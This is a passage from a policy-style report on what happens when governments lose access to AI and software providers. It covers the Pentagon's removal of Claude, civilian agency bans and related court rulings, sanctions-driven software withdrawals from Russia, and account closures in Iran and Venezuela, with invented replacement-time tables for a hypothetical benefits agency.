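The Pentagon missed its deadline. Eight days later, Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (quoted in Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He could have been counting systems, users or requests, which would give different percentages. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10 per cent might include the hardest ones to replace.

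On 5 October, 213 days after the removal order and 33 days after the deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre republished the story in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). According to the Russian-language site Hronika.info, the BBC's sources, who included former military staff and contractors, said Claude was still being actively used for data analysis the week before. If any of that analysis ran in Maven, Michael's account of an early move was too optimistic.

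The cause of the delay is uncertain. The Spanish news site Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says that nobody has explained it. A South Korean account of the BBC story, 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. This explanation fits the other evidence, but some staff were also in no hurry.

Reuters found in March that some Pentagon users were putting off the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Some contractors had to decide whether to switch fully to a rival or remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. The 213 days therefore include deliberate delays.

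A department that used Saunders' figure of 12 to 18 months to plan the phase-out would still have expected it to take about twice as long as it did. It may have gone faster because most of the work only required replacing the model inside an existing system, or because the Pentagon sped up its approvals.

It is harder to judge whether the substitutes work as well as Claude. In March a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. The contractor was describing opponents of the ban, Michael was defending it, and neither offered test results. The models had also changed in the six months between their remarks.

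Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do what took four hours on government systems. That difference doesn't measure the effect of the ban, because the official was comparing a private subscription with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where the official complained of having no API access and no way to build agents. Anthropic and the Pentagon were still discussing whether to put Claude on that platform when their talks failed.

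Better evidence of the loss comes from what staff did in the meantime. One Pentagon official told Reuters that people had gone back to searching some large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Timing the same searches in Claude and Excel would have measured how much those tasks depended on Claude, but the reporting includes no such timings.

### How fast civilian agencies moved

Civilian agencies had no six-month allowance unless they counted as heavier users, and many switched Claude off within days. The district court's order lists their steps:

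| Agency | Days after 27 February | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | 0 | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform it runs for other agencies |
| Office of Personnel Management | 0 | Blocked access to Claude |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1 | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 3 | Told staff to identify dependencies and alternatives, having announced that it would disable Claude |
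| Veterans Affairs | 4 | Suspended Claude until further guidance |
| Treasury | 7 | Had removed Anthropic's models from its systems |

The Treasury removed Claude in a week, while the Pentagon took seven months. Much of the difference probably comes from how each used the model. Many civilian staff had Claude as a chat product under the low-price federal deals, and an administrator can block a chat product with one setting. The Pentagon had to remove the model from systems that other work relied on.

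However, these dates measure only how quickly an agency can turn a model off. Replacement time runs until a substitute works as well as the service requires. The court, which had to decide whether the bans were lawful, did not record replacement times. HHS did not ask its staff what depended on Claude until after the ban, so it could not have known beforehand what it would lose.

There is little documentation of what replaced Claude. The Food and Drug Administration's chatbot, Elsa, began moving to Gemini. The court also mentions a company with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract that switched to a competing model for its work with the agency. This may be the same change.

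Some offices stopped work instead of changing models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause projects it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Switching costs for those teams would be close to zero, even though their projects had stopped. The benefits agency should therefore record paused work as part of its loss.

Government suppliers also bore part of the cost. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and were reengineering products for the Pentagon, without clear guidance on what to do when a product already contained something made with Claude's help. Over a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the ban meant for them. These costs would not appear in any agency's estimate of leaving its provider unless the suppliers passed them on in higher prices.

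### Two courts and a partial return

Most civilian bans were legally in force for four weeks at most. On 26 March, District Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders, so agencies could use Claude again but did not have to.

The Pentagon had also acted under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review actions under that law, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation. According to MeriTalk, the two decisions together meant that Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon work.

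The final rulings followed the same pattern. On 27 August Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her order still lets the Pentagon choose another provider (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A few days later Michael said that the company remained a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

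The appeals court's reasoning bears on how much a government depends on a provider when it runs the provider's model on its own machines. By the final rulings, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could access the copies of Claude already on the Pentagon's networks. But the Pentagon would need new versions trained by Anthropic, and the judges agreed that it could not keep using AI "trapped in amber". They treated reliance on future versions as a risk regardless of the supplier's intentions.

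Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

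Claude has meanwhile returned to civilian government. In October, Anthropic extended its federal discount. HHS had said after the ban that it would disable Claude, but in October it planned to give Anthropic an interim contract.

Even the Pentagon's exit may have been incomplete. In April, according to news reports cited by the district court, the Defense Department's National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. The October announcement may not cover that work, and it is unclear how many units, if any, received formal exemptions.

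### What a cutoff would have taken away

The government set its own deadline and could miss it without losing anything. Claude kept running on the Pentagon's networks for the 33 days after the deadline because nobody outside could switch it off. An office that uses a model through an API would not have had that extra time, as customers learned when Anthropic withdrew its newest models in June.

The US government could also leave Claude faster because rival vendors were willing to replace it. OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the ban, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. A foreign ministry cut off by an American order could not count on having willing replacements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another vendor.

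These advantages suggest that a cutoff would do more damage than this exit did. But a determined department could need less than 213 days to replace its model, since some users delayed and the old model still worked. A department that lost its model overnight would probably hurry more and accept a rougher substitute. So we can't treat 213 days as an upper or lower limit on replacement time after a cutoff.

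The case also provides little evidence about costs. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models substantial but gave no figure. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, but that is the price of the whole system. The removal can therefore serve as a check on the benefits agency's estimates of how long its steps will take, but not on its estimates in euros.

### Adding waiting time to the benefits agency's estimate

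The benefits agency would need 405 staff-days to leave Provider A while staying with the same cloud company: 115 for the tuned model, 275 for the workflow and 15 for the search index. The Pentagon's experience suggests that the agency should also record how many calendar days each step takes.

| Step (all figures invented) | Staff-days | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| Security approval of Provider B's model | 30 | 90 |
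| Replacing the tuned model, with three rounds of grading | 115 | 56 |
| Testing the whole workflow | 20 | 14 |
| Training clerks | 150 | 7 |
| Porting connections, safety settings and search index | 90 | During the steps above |
| Total | 405 | 167 |

The agency can't send real claimants' letters to Provider B before the approval, so the grading has to wait. In the meantime, developers can port most of the connections using made-up letters.

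Security approval accounts for 7 per cent of the work but more than half of the time. If it took 12 months, the low end of Saunders' range, the total time would rise from 167 days to 442, but the staff-days would stay the same. Training the clerks is the largest item in the budget but takes only a week.

The agency could have Provider B's model approved now, while Provider A's still works. That would cost €12,000 and cut the replacement time to 77 days. The agency would then have to repeat part of the review whenever Provider B replaced the model. With two releases a year and ten staff-days per review, this would cost €8,000 a year.

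## What a long cutoff did to Russia

The Pentagon chose when to leave Claude, but Russian organisations lost software because their suppliers withdrew. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, American and European software companies stopped selling in Russia, and in 2024 Microsoft began disconnecting Russian companies from its cloud products. Most of the lost products were office, accounting and design software, so the case is not evidence of how an office copes without a frontier model. But the cutoff has lasted nearly five years, long enough to see how slowly a country replaces lost software.

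### Eight facts to record for each cutoff

Cutoffs differ in country, product and cause. A government can compare them only if it records the same facts about each one:

| Fact | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Who decided, and in response to what |
| Notice period | Days between learning that access would end and losing it |
| Scope | Which customers and products the decision covered |
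| Overcompliance | What the provider withdrew beyond that |
| What kept working | Products and data still usable the day after |
| Workarounds | How customers kept using the product anyway |
| Replacement time | Days until a substitute worked as well as the service required |
| Reversal | Whether and when access came back |

The length of the notice period depends on which date counts as the start of the cutoff: the day a rule appears, the day a provider writes to its customers, or the day the service stops. In the Russian case, these dates are up to five months apart. Replacement time is the hardest entry to fill in because nobody announces when a substitute becomes good enough.

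### Companies moved before the law did

The first withdrawals were the companies' own decisions, and five large suppliers acted within two weeks of the invasion:

| Company | Date in 2022 | What it stopped | What it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2 March | All operations in Russia | Nothing |
| SAP | 2 March | New sales | Support for installed software, until the end of 2023 |
| Microsoft | 4 March | New sales | Existing contracts |
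| Amazon | 8 March | New cloud accounts | Existing cloud accounts |
| Google | 10 March | Advertising and new cloud accounts | Search, Gmail and YouTube |

Oracle, which sells databases and business software, suspended its operations in Russia without notice. *Oracle suspends operations in Russia, SAP pauses sales* (Dave and Dang, 2022) reports that Oracle announced the suspension on Twitter about three hours after a Ukrainian minister appealed to the company there. The timing suggests that the appeal prompted the suspension but doesn't prove it, because Oracle's message said the suspension had already happened. A Russian industry representative quoted in The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services* said that Oracle left "along with prepaid licenses", and that distributors, installers and customers then took each other to court.

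The others left more slowly. Microsoft suspended new sales on 4 March. In June it cut back its Russian business, affecting more than 400 staff, but promised to fulfil existing contracts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft scales down Russia operations, which may affect more than 400 employees*. Google (2022) confirmed its pause on 10 March. Silicon Republic's *AWS is no longer accepting new customers in Russia and Belarus* (2022) dates Amazon's confirmation to 8 March. Amazon's step probably had little direct effect on the Russian state, since the company says it has a long-standing policy of not doing business with the Russian government.

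SAP, a German company whose software runs the accounts and supply chains of large organisations, withdrew from Russia in stages. It halted new sales on 2 March 2022, announced on 24 March that it would close its Russian cloud operations, and in April added that it would also end support for software installed on customers' machines (Davis, 2022, *SAP Exits Russia, Shuts Down Cloud*). *SAP plans to discontinue support for Russian & Belarusian customers* (Reuters, 2023) reports that SAP let the support contracts expire at the end of 2023.

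SAP wrote in its April statement that it had "gone beyond sanctions", which is close to an admission of overcompliance. It had reason to stress this because critics were accusing it of leaving too slowly. But the claim is credible, since the EU did not ban the sale of such software to Russian companies until twenty months later. Luka Mucic, SAP's finance chief, said that closing a cloud operation would normally take a year to prepare.

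### What the rules added

Governments later made much of this compulsory. Three rules matter most for software and AI:

| Rule | Made public | In force | Days between | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on business and design software | 18 December 2023 | 20 March 2024, for existing contracts | 93 | Software for managing companies and for industrial design, including updates |
| US ban on related services | 12 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 92 | IT consultancy, plus support and cloud services for similar software |
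| EU ban on AI services | 23 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 33 | Access to models, and to platforms for training, fine-tuning or running them |

The European Commission's *Software* (2024) gives the dates for the software ban. *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), from OFAC, the US Treasury office that runs sanctions, gives those for the American rule. The Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) announced the AI ban, and Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) gives the date it took effect. Customers of AI services had about a third as much time as software customers.

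The rules also differ in whom they cover. The EU bans apply to the Russian government and companies established in Russia, but not to private individuals, according to the European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026). The American rule covers anyone located in Russia, with exceptions such as companies that Americans own or control. National authorities in the EU can permit a banned service for certain purposes, including software that is critical for human health and safety. The Commission notes that the European supplier typically applies for the permit, rather than the Russian customer. A Russian hospital could therefore qualify for an exception and still lose its software because the supplier didn't think applying was worth the trouble.

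The start of a cutoff can be dated from the law, the supplier's notice or the disconnection itself, and when Microsoft applied the EU software ban in Russia, these dates were months apart. The EU introduced the ban on 18 December 2023. In early March 2024 Microsoft wrote to Russian customers that it had to end some of their subscriptions by 20 March, after which they would lose the products "or any data stored in them", as BleepingComputer (2024) quotes the letter. Softline, a large Russian reseller, then said that Microsoft had agreed to wait until the end of the month. The disconnections began on the evening of 16 May, in batches of five to ten customers, according to Interfax's *Microsoft starts rolling disconnection of its cloud products in Russia* (2024). Customers who watched the law had 150 days in the end, and those who waited for the letter had about ten weeks, though neither group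 could have known this in March.

It is harder to establish how much Microsoft overcomplied, because its letter did not name the products. The EU list covers programs for accounting, customer records, business analysis, project management and industrial design. The Russian news agency TASS compiled a list of more than 50 products that also included ordinary office tools such as Teams, OneDrive and Excel. Microsoft may have found it safer to end whole bundles than to remove the banned part of each. When the disconnections began, Interfax listed Power BI, Visio and Project among the suspended subscriptions, and Power BI and Project fit the EU's categories well. According to the same report, Softline expected Teams, OneDrive, Azure, Office 365 and all versions of Excel to be blocked too. If Softline was right, Microsoft withdrew far more than the EU list required.

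None of these rules has been reversed. Each new one widened the last, and the 2025 package also requires EU suppliers to get prior authorisation for any service to the Russian government that the bans do not already cover.

### Why installed software outlived the cloud

Mucic compared SAP's installed software to a car that a Russian had bought the day before the invasion. It would still drive, at least until it needed parts that were no longer available. SAP could not switch this software off remotely because customers ran complete copies on their own computers. Cloud customers have no complete copy, and the provider's computers do the work each time a user opens a file or a report, so the provider can end the service by refusing those requests.

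Customers who lose a cloud service may also lose their data. SAP let cloud customers who were not under sanctions choose to have their data deleted, sent to them, or moved to a data centre outside Russia. Microsoft's customers had to make their own copies before the deadline. The industry representative quoted in The Record said that Microsoft's warning had given them the chance to do so, and that some suppliers had given no warning.

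Installed software loses value over time. The EU ban covers updates, and the European Commission says it is meant to deprive Russian users of the latest software. A payroll program without updates still runs, but it applies last year's tax rates, and nobody fixes the security holes that attackers find. Some installed programs also check with their maker that the licence is valid, and Softline expected Microsoft to block the keys for Office and Visio. Customers can also lose the legal right to use software. Oracle's *Update for Russian and Belarusian companies, subsidiaries, and partners* says its products are not currently authorised for use in Russia, although that statement alone does not stop a database on a Russian server from running.

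A model that an office uses over the internet behaves like the cloud product. The copies of Claude on the Pentagon's own networks were closer to Mucic's car. A downloaded open-weight model is the most durable, because it has no licence key that anyone can block.

The benefits agency, whose figures are all invented, uses Provider A's model on a cloud company's machines. It needs 167 days to replace the model, or 77 if it has already had Provider B's model approved. The notice periods in Russia would have left it without a model for this long:

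| Notice that customers received | Days of notice | Gap if replacement takes 167 days | Gap if it takes 77 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's suspension | 0 | 167 | 77 |
| Microsoft's letter, by its stated deadline | about 14 | about 153 | about 63 |
| EU ban on AI services | 33 | 134 | 44 |
| US ban on software services | 92 | 75 | 0 |

Benefit payments start to run late after three days, so even an agency that had approved its second provider would pay benefits late in the first three rows. Microsoft's unexpected delay until 16 May would have cut the gaps in the second row to about 96 days and 6 days, but an agency can't plan on such a delay.

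### Workarounds

Many Russian organisations kept using products they could no longer buy openly. According to BleepingComputer, many had bought Microsoft subscriptions through foreign accounts. The Record reports that government agencies and large companies obtained banned technology through intermediaries in other countries, and that Cisco network equipment was still arriving through resellers in Asia and Turkey a year after the company had left Russia.

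A provider sometimes helped its Russian customers keep their service. The Kyiv Independent's *Germany's software giant SAP keeps its Russian clients* describes a letter that SAP sent them on 23 March 2022, a day before it announced that it would close its Russian cloud. The letter recommended that customers move their data to centres outside Russia so they could keep using the service. SAP later said that it would not renew those subscriptions. Oracle, by contrast, ruled out such arrangements, including support through other companies.

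Workarounds make a cutoff look milder than it is. A ministry that buys accounts through a reseller in a third country appears to have kept its service, but it has no contract to enforce and can lose access again without warning. Workarounds also reduce the pressure to find a replacement, so the recorded replacement time is longer.

### The shortage that officials expected in 2022

The earliest estimate of damage to the Russian state came from the newspaper Kommersant on 15 March 2022. Its sources said that the digital ministry and large operators of computing equipment, including the bank Sber and the telecoms company Rostelecom, had discussed a coming shortage at a meeting on 9 March. OODA Loop's *Russia Faces IT Crisis With Only Two Months of Data Storage Capacity* and Stratfor's *Russia* (2022) both repeat an estimate of about two months before capacity ran out. Stratfor adds that many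 federal and regional offices used foreign cloud storage before the invasion.

Blocks and Files' *Could Russia plug the cloud gap with abandoned Western tech?* notes that early translations described a shortage of storage, whereas Kommersant had reported a shortage of computing power for state information systems. A government can respond to a storage shortage by deleting old files, but it has to ration computing power or buy more machines. Russia's proposals covered both problems. DCD's *Russian govt faces computing shortage due to sanctions* describes a plan to release telecoms companies from duties to expand their storage of users' data by 15 per cent and to store video traffic. Officials also considered taking over equipment that departing companies had left behind, and expected less critical services such as entertainment to suffer first.

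These accounts all depend on one newspaper's unnamed sources and describe a forecast, so they are poor evidence of how large the shortage became. They are still good evidence that officials had not known how much of the state's work depended on foreign clouds, because a ministry with a complete inventory would not have needed an emergency meeting to find out.

The episode matters for AI because large models need a lot of computing power. A government that lost its provider and switched to an open-weight model on its own machines would need those machines at the same time as every other office that had lost its cloud. The 2025 EU package also bans access to high-performance computing, including the graphics chips that run AI models, which removes one alternative.

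### Deadlines that moved to 2036

Russia's deadlines for replacing foreign software give a rough idea of how long replacement takes. In 2022 the authorities planned to switch critical infrastructure to Russian software within two years, according to the trade site CNews (2026). ComNews (2026), another trade site, reports that replacement was not complete by the deadline of 1 January 2025.

The Russian government's Resolution No. 1522 (2026), dated 14 November, sets a new timetable. Kommersant (2026) gives the main dates:

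- 1 September 2028 is the general deadline.
- Operators have until 1 January 2031 if the project to develop a Russian replacement is complete by March 2028 and they have signed a contract to install it.
- They have until 1 January 2036 if that project has started but is not complete.

All sites in the third and lowest category of importance also have until 2036. In May the digital ministry proposed a general deadline of 1 January 2028, which slipped by eight months while officials were still drafting the rule.

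The 2031 date may be the most useful figure here for estimating replacement time. It applies where the substitute already exists, so the government allows almost three years just to install and adapt it.

*Росія відклала перехід на власне програмне забезпечення до 2036 року*, an article on the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews that cites The Moscow Times, reports that 92 per cent of critical infrastructure sites, including systems that control power stations, trains and communications networks, have until 2036 to switch to Russian software. Most of these sites have the later date because they belong to the lowest category, and some may already have replaced much of their software, so the 92 per cent is not a failure rate. The resolution that sets the deadlines applies only to critical infrastructure, so it doesn't show how far ordinary ministries have switched their office programs.

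Russia's digital minister gave a more optimistic account, claiming that users were moving to Russian versions of Linux, a free operating system, according to Kyiv Post. The Record reported in March 2024 that Microsoft's reach was up to 90 per cent of corporate and state customers and that many had not hurried to switch. Both accounts can be true if people were moving slowly from a very high level of Microsoft use. But the government's own extensions fit The Record's account better, and a government has little reason to exaggerate its delays.

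A legal deadline is still an imperfect measure. Much of the foreign software kept working, so operators could postpone replacing it without stopping a train or a power station. Had it all stopped in March 2022, they would have replaced some of it sooner and operated badly without the rest. The dates therefore show how long replacement takes while the old system still partly works, and are weaker evidence about an overnight loss.

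The evidence about time is much better than the evidence about money. The lawsuits over Oracle's prepaid licences show that customers lost some of what they had paid, but they do not establish the cost to the country as a whole. Estimating that would also require separating the cost of replacing software from the costs of the war and the other sanctions, which nobody can do from software budgets alone.

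### How Russia obtains AI

Russia can still supply its offices with AI because it has its own developers. Sber, a state-controlled bank, makes a family of models called GigaChat, and the internet company Yandex makes YandexGPT. Yandex said in 2025 that it had used the parameters of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro. Later that year Sber released the parameters of a large GigaChat model, which it said it had trained from scratch.

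Building on a foreign open-weight model gives Yandex a strong start at low cost, and Alibaba cannot take back a file that Yandex already has. But if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, Russian models that rely on them would gradually fall behind.

American models are harder to reach because OpenAI and Anthropic do not include Russia among the countries they serve. A clerk with a foreign account might still get through, as companies did with Microsoft, but the government could not build a public service on that. The American rule of 2024 does not name AI models, but the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2025) explicitly prohibits access to them and to platforms for training, fine-tuning and running them. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update* (2026), the Commission's later guidance applies this ban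 to hosted models whether customers reach them through an API or a cloud platform.

The ban's practical effect on Russia is probably modest, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. It matters more as a precedent, because a group of governments has now used a sanctions law to restrict access to AI models, with about a month's notice and no extra time for contracts already signed.

It is unclear how much Russian offices depend on any of these models. Nuriev (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in the public administration system*, finds that Russia has no dedicated law on AI in public administration.

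### How far the comparison holds

Russia was better prepared than most countries would be. Western sanctions after it annexed Crimea in 2014 gave it eight years' warning, and from 2016 state buyers had to prefer programs on an official register of Russian software. Russian companies could also offer substitutes for foreign email, file storage and operating systems. Even so, Epifanova and Dietrich (2022) judged in *Russia's Quest for Digital Sovereignty*, published the month Russia invaded Ukraine, that the government was not putting enough resources into digital development to achieve its aims. A state with no warning and no software industry would probably take longer to replace foreign software.

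Chinese suppliers helped less than their size would suggest, at least at first. DCD mentions unconfirmed reports that Huawei suspended server sales in Russia in 2022 while it assessed the situation. Moving state data to a Chinese cloud would also have left the Russian government dependent on a foreign provider.

Other differences make the Russian case look worse than a typical cutoff would be. Russia lost most of its Western suppliers at about the same time, along with much of the hardware it would have needed to replace them. Models are also easier to replace than the software that runs a bank or a factory. The Record reports that large Russian banks asked for time until 2027 because they had no comparable substitute for SAP and Oracle.

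Russia's timetable is far too pessimistic for the benefits agency if only Provider A cuts off service. It fits better if a US government order covers every American developer, because the agency would then lose Provider B too, and the 30 staff-days spent approving it would be wasted.

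## What abrupt cutoffs did in Iran and Venezuela

Most suppliers left Russia, a large market, in stages. In Iran and Venezuela, where American software companies earn far less, they closed accounts with three weeks' notice or none, including some accounts that sanctions did not cover. The three best-documented cases involve a chat service, a code-hosting service and design software. Few of the people known to have lost access worked for a government, so the cases are better evidence of how companies apply sanctions than of what a ministry would lose.

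### Slack's mistaken closures

On 19 December 2018, the workplace messaging service Slack updated its system for estimating users' locations to comply with US embargoes, and closed accounts far outside the embargoed countries. SiliconANGLE's *US sanctions prompt Slack to close accounts* (2018) describes users in Finland, Canada and the United States who woke up locked out, including one who had legally visited Cuba many years earlier.

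Slack estimated location mainly from IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, so someone who had visited Tehran on holiday could look like a resident. In *An apology and an update* (2018), published two days after the change, Slack admitted a series of mistakes and said it had restored most of the accounts it had wrongly closed. It also apologised for communicating so badly with the people whose accounts it had meant to close. Slack declined to tell the Associated Press (2018) how many users the change had affected, so outsiders cannot calculate the error rate.

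Banned Slack users had no time to save their conversations, according to Boing Boing's *Slack reportedly bans Iranian users, even if they're not in Iran* (2018). Mahsa Alimardani, an Oxford researcher quoted there, called the company "either incompetent at OFAC interpretation or racist". Slack replied that it holds no information about nationality or ethnicity. It said it would start blocking connections from embargoed countries without closing travellers' accounts, so they could log back in once they left.

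Some people waited much longer than two days. In July 2021 a contributor to WordPress, the free website software, asked the project for help in a ticket titled *slack block users from Iran*. The project's administrators could normally reactivate accounts in their own Slack workspace, but not the contributor's, which Slack itself had apparently closed. A ministry's administrators would likewise be unable to restore an account that a provider had closed.

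### GitHub's locked code

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores program code in repositories that their owners can keep public or private. In July 2019 it restricted private repositories and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea but left public repositories open, GeekWire reported. Nat Friedman, then its chief executive, said the company had worked hard to do no more than the law required. Thurrott's *GitHub Restricts Developers in Iran and Syria Following U.S. Sanctions* describes a widely read complaint that accused GitHub of locking developers out without warning or a chance to back up their work.

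GitHub's current rules still bar users under certain trade restrictions from downloading or deleting their private code, because the company believes the law forbids it. People with free individual accounts can recover the code by permanently making the repository public. A benefits ministry could hardly publish the software that decides its payments, and it might not have that option because it is an organisation. As with a closed cloud account, the ministry could recover only what it had already copied elsewhere.

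The restrictions on Iranian developers lasted about 17 months. On 5 January 2021, GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* that it had a US licence to offer Iranians all of its services, free and paid. Friedman, quoted by MSPoweruser, said the company had spent two years showing OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, that developers' access served American foreign policy on free speech. A small company might not be able to afford that effort for a market that brings in almost no revenue. In *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021), the Center for Human Rights in Iran urged companies to devote legal and technical resources to licence applications, and asked Washington to simplify the applications and set up payment channels.

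Even a licensed service can fail if a company it depends on refuses to take part. GitHub warns that its payment processors may block payments from Iran.

### Licences that leave ministries out

OFAC has issued a general licence that lets any company provide tools for communicating over the internet in Iran without applying individually. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2022), the earlier version went more than eight years without an update before OFAC expanded it in September 2022, during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini. OFAC moved the permission into its permanent regulations in May 2024.

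OFAC (2024) lists chat, email, video calls, collaboration platforms, online learning and automated translation among the permitted uses. It excludes software for managing an organisation, such as payroll software, and it also excludes the Iranian government, apart from a narrow exception. If the benefits agency were Iranian, both exclusions would apply, because it is a public body and its claims system is more like payroll software than chat.

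GitHub's licence has a similar limit. An Iranian university can open an account to work with its students, but nobody may use GitHub on behalf of a sanctioned country's government. The licences therefore restored access mainly for private users, and reports of restored service are weak evidence about ministries' access. OFAC's guidance predates the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, so a supplier would have to check that the permission is still in force.

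Iranians who lack official access can use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country. OFAC permits companies to supply VPN software to Iran, though the service a user reaches through the VPN may still prohibit this. It is hard to establish how many developers work this way or how much time they lose by it, because people who hide their location from a provider have reason to hide it from a survey too.

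Iran has built the National Information Network, which keeps banks and other domestic services running when the government cuts connections abroad, as it did for about a week in November 2019. Neither a domestic network nor domestic record storage preserves access to an AI model that runs abroad.

### Adobe's three weeks

Executive Order 13884, signed on 5 August 2019, froze the Venezuelan government's property under US jurisdiction and barred Americans from dealing with that government. Two months later, Adobe told its Venezuelan users that it would close every account in the country on 28 October. In a notice quoted by The Hacker News (2019), Adobe said the order in practice prohibited almost all transactions between American companies and people in Venezuela.

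The US Treasury reads the order much more narrowly. OFAC (2023) explains that Americans may deal with Venezuela and its people as long as no blocked person is involved. On the day of the order, OFAC's *General License No. 25* (2019) even allowed companies to supply the Venezuelan government with email, chat, web hosting and similar services. That licence did not settle Adobe's case, because Photoshop is not a communication service. But Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) noted that the order covered the government's property, not business with private citizens.

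Adobe first said that the order also prevented it from giving refunds. By 9 October it had changed its position. A statement printed by PetaPixel (2019) moved the closure to 29 October and promised refunds by the end of the month to customers who had bought directly from Adobe. *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions* (Thacker, 2019) reported that the company also kept Behance, its site for displaying creative work, available in Venezuela. The order had not changed between the two statements, so Adobe's refusal to give refunds had been based on its own interpretation of the order.

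Adobe then called off the closure after receiving a US licence to provide all its digital media products in Venezuela. It gave subscribers 90 free days, which for monthly customers began on 28 October, and promised to restore access within a week to anyone who had lost it. Enterprise licences were not affected.

Adobe got its licence for Venezuela in about three weeks, while GitHub took up to two years to get one for Iran. The Iranian embargo forbids most services to the whole country, so GitHub needed an exception. Adobe may have needed only an assurance that it could keep serving private customers.

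Customers had few ways to protect themselves in the meantime. The Next Web (2019) noted that Adobe had moved to subscriptions in 2013 and no longer sold permanent licences, so a designer had no purchased copy to fall back on, unlike SAP's Russian customers, who kept using theirs. With three weeks' notice, the hypothetical benefits agency would go 146 days without a model, or 56 days if it had already approved a second provider.

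### Who can use AI models today

Neither Iran nor Venezuela appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* or in its list for the API. OpenAI also blocks customers who pay with methods from outside the listed countries, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Anthropic's terms prohibit use in certain regions because of legal, regulatory and security risks, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).

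US sanctions on Venezuela have loosened since US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Washington eased restrictions on oil that month, and Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues General Licenses Authorizing Activity in Venezuelan Telecommunications Sector* (2026) describes a series of further licences. According to OFAC's *What activities does Venezuela General License (GL) 61 authorize?*, one from August permits software and cloud services for telecommunications, even to the state telephone company. But Martinez's *Venezuela Sanctions Explained* (2026) reports that the sanctions regulations remain in force and the state oil company is still blocked.

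The AI companies had not followed by late November. *Delcy Rodríguez ordena gestionar desbloqueo de plataformas de IA en el país* (El Sol de Margarita, 2026) reported that Venezuelans who opened ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot or Claude still saw a message that the service was unavailable in their region. On 20 November Rodríguez, the acting president, told the foreign minister not to sleep until the companies had lifted the blocks. He can ask, but the American companies decide who gets access, as *Venezuela Seeks Access to ChatGPT and Claude* (Santos, 2026) points out. On 1 December *Damasco gestiona el acceso oficial a OpenAI en Venezuela* (Últimas Noticias, 2026) reported talks with OpenAI about official access.

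Sanctions alone are a poor explanation for the exclusion of private Venezuelans, because OFAC lets American companies do business with them. OpenAI also serves Afghanistan, whose Taliban rulers are under US sanctions. The companies may have other reasons, such as fraud, payment problems or the cost of checking customers for links to the state.

Iran's exclusion has a firmer legal basis, though its limits are unclear. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, has the same mass-market export classification that the communications licence accepts for other software, yet GitHub does not offer it in Iran. The obstacle is probably that the assistant is for writing code, which is not communication. After the United States relaxed its sanctions on Syria, GitHub announced that it would restore full accounts there and add Copilot, and it expected the changes to reach users within a week. A clear change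 in the law can evidently bring an AI service back quickly when the provider wants to return.

### Why companies cut more than the law requires

Overcompliance can be a sensible choice for the company even when it is bad for everyone else. A company deciding whether to keep serving a country gains the profit from its customers there, R. It pays for screening them, S, and runs a risk of penalties, which is the chance of being caught in a violation, p, times the fine, F. It should stay only if

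R > S + p × F

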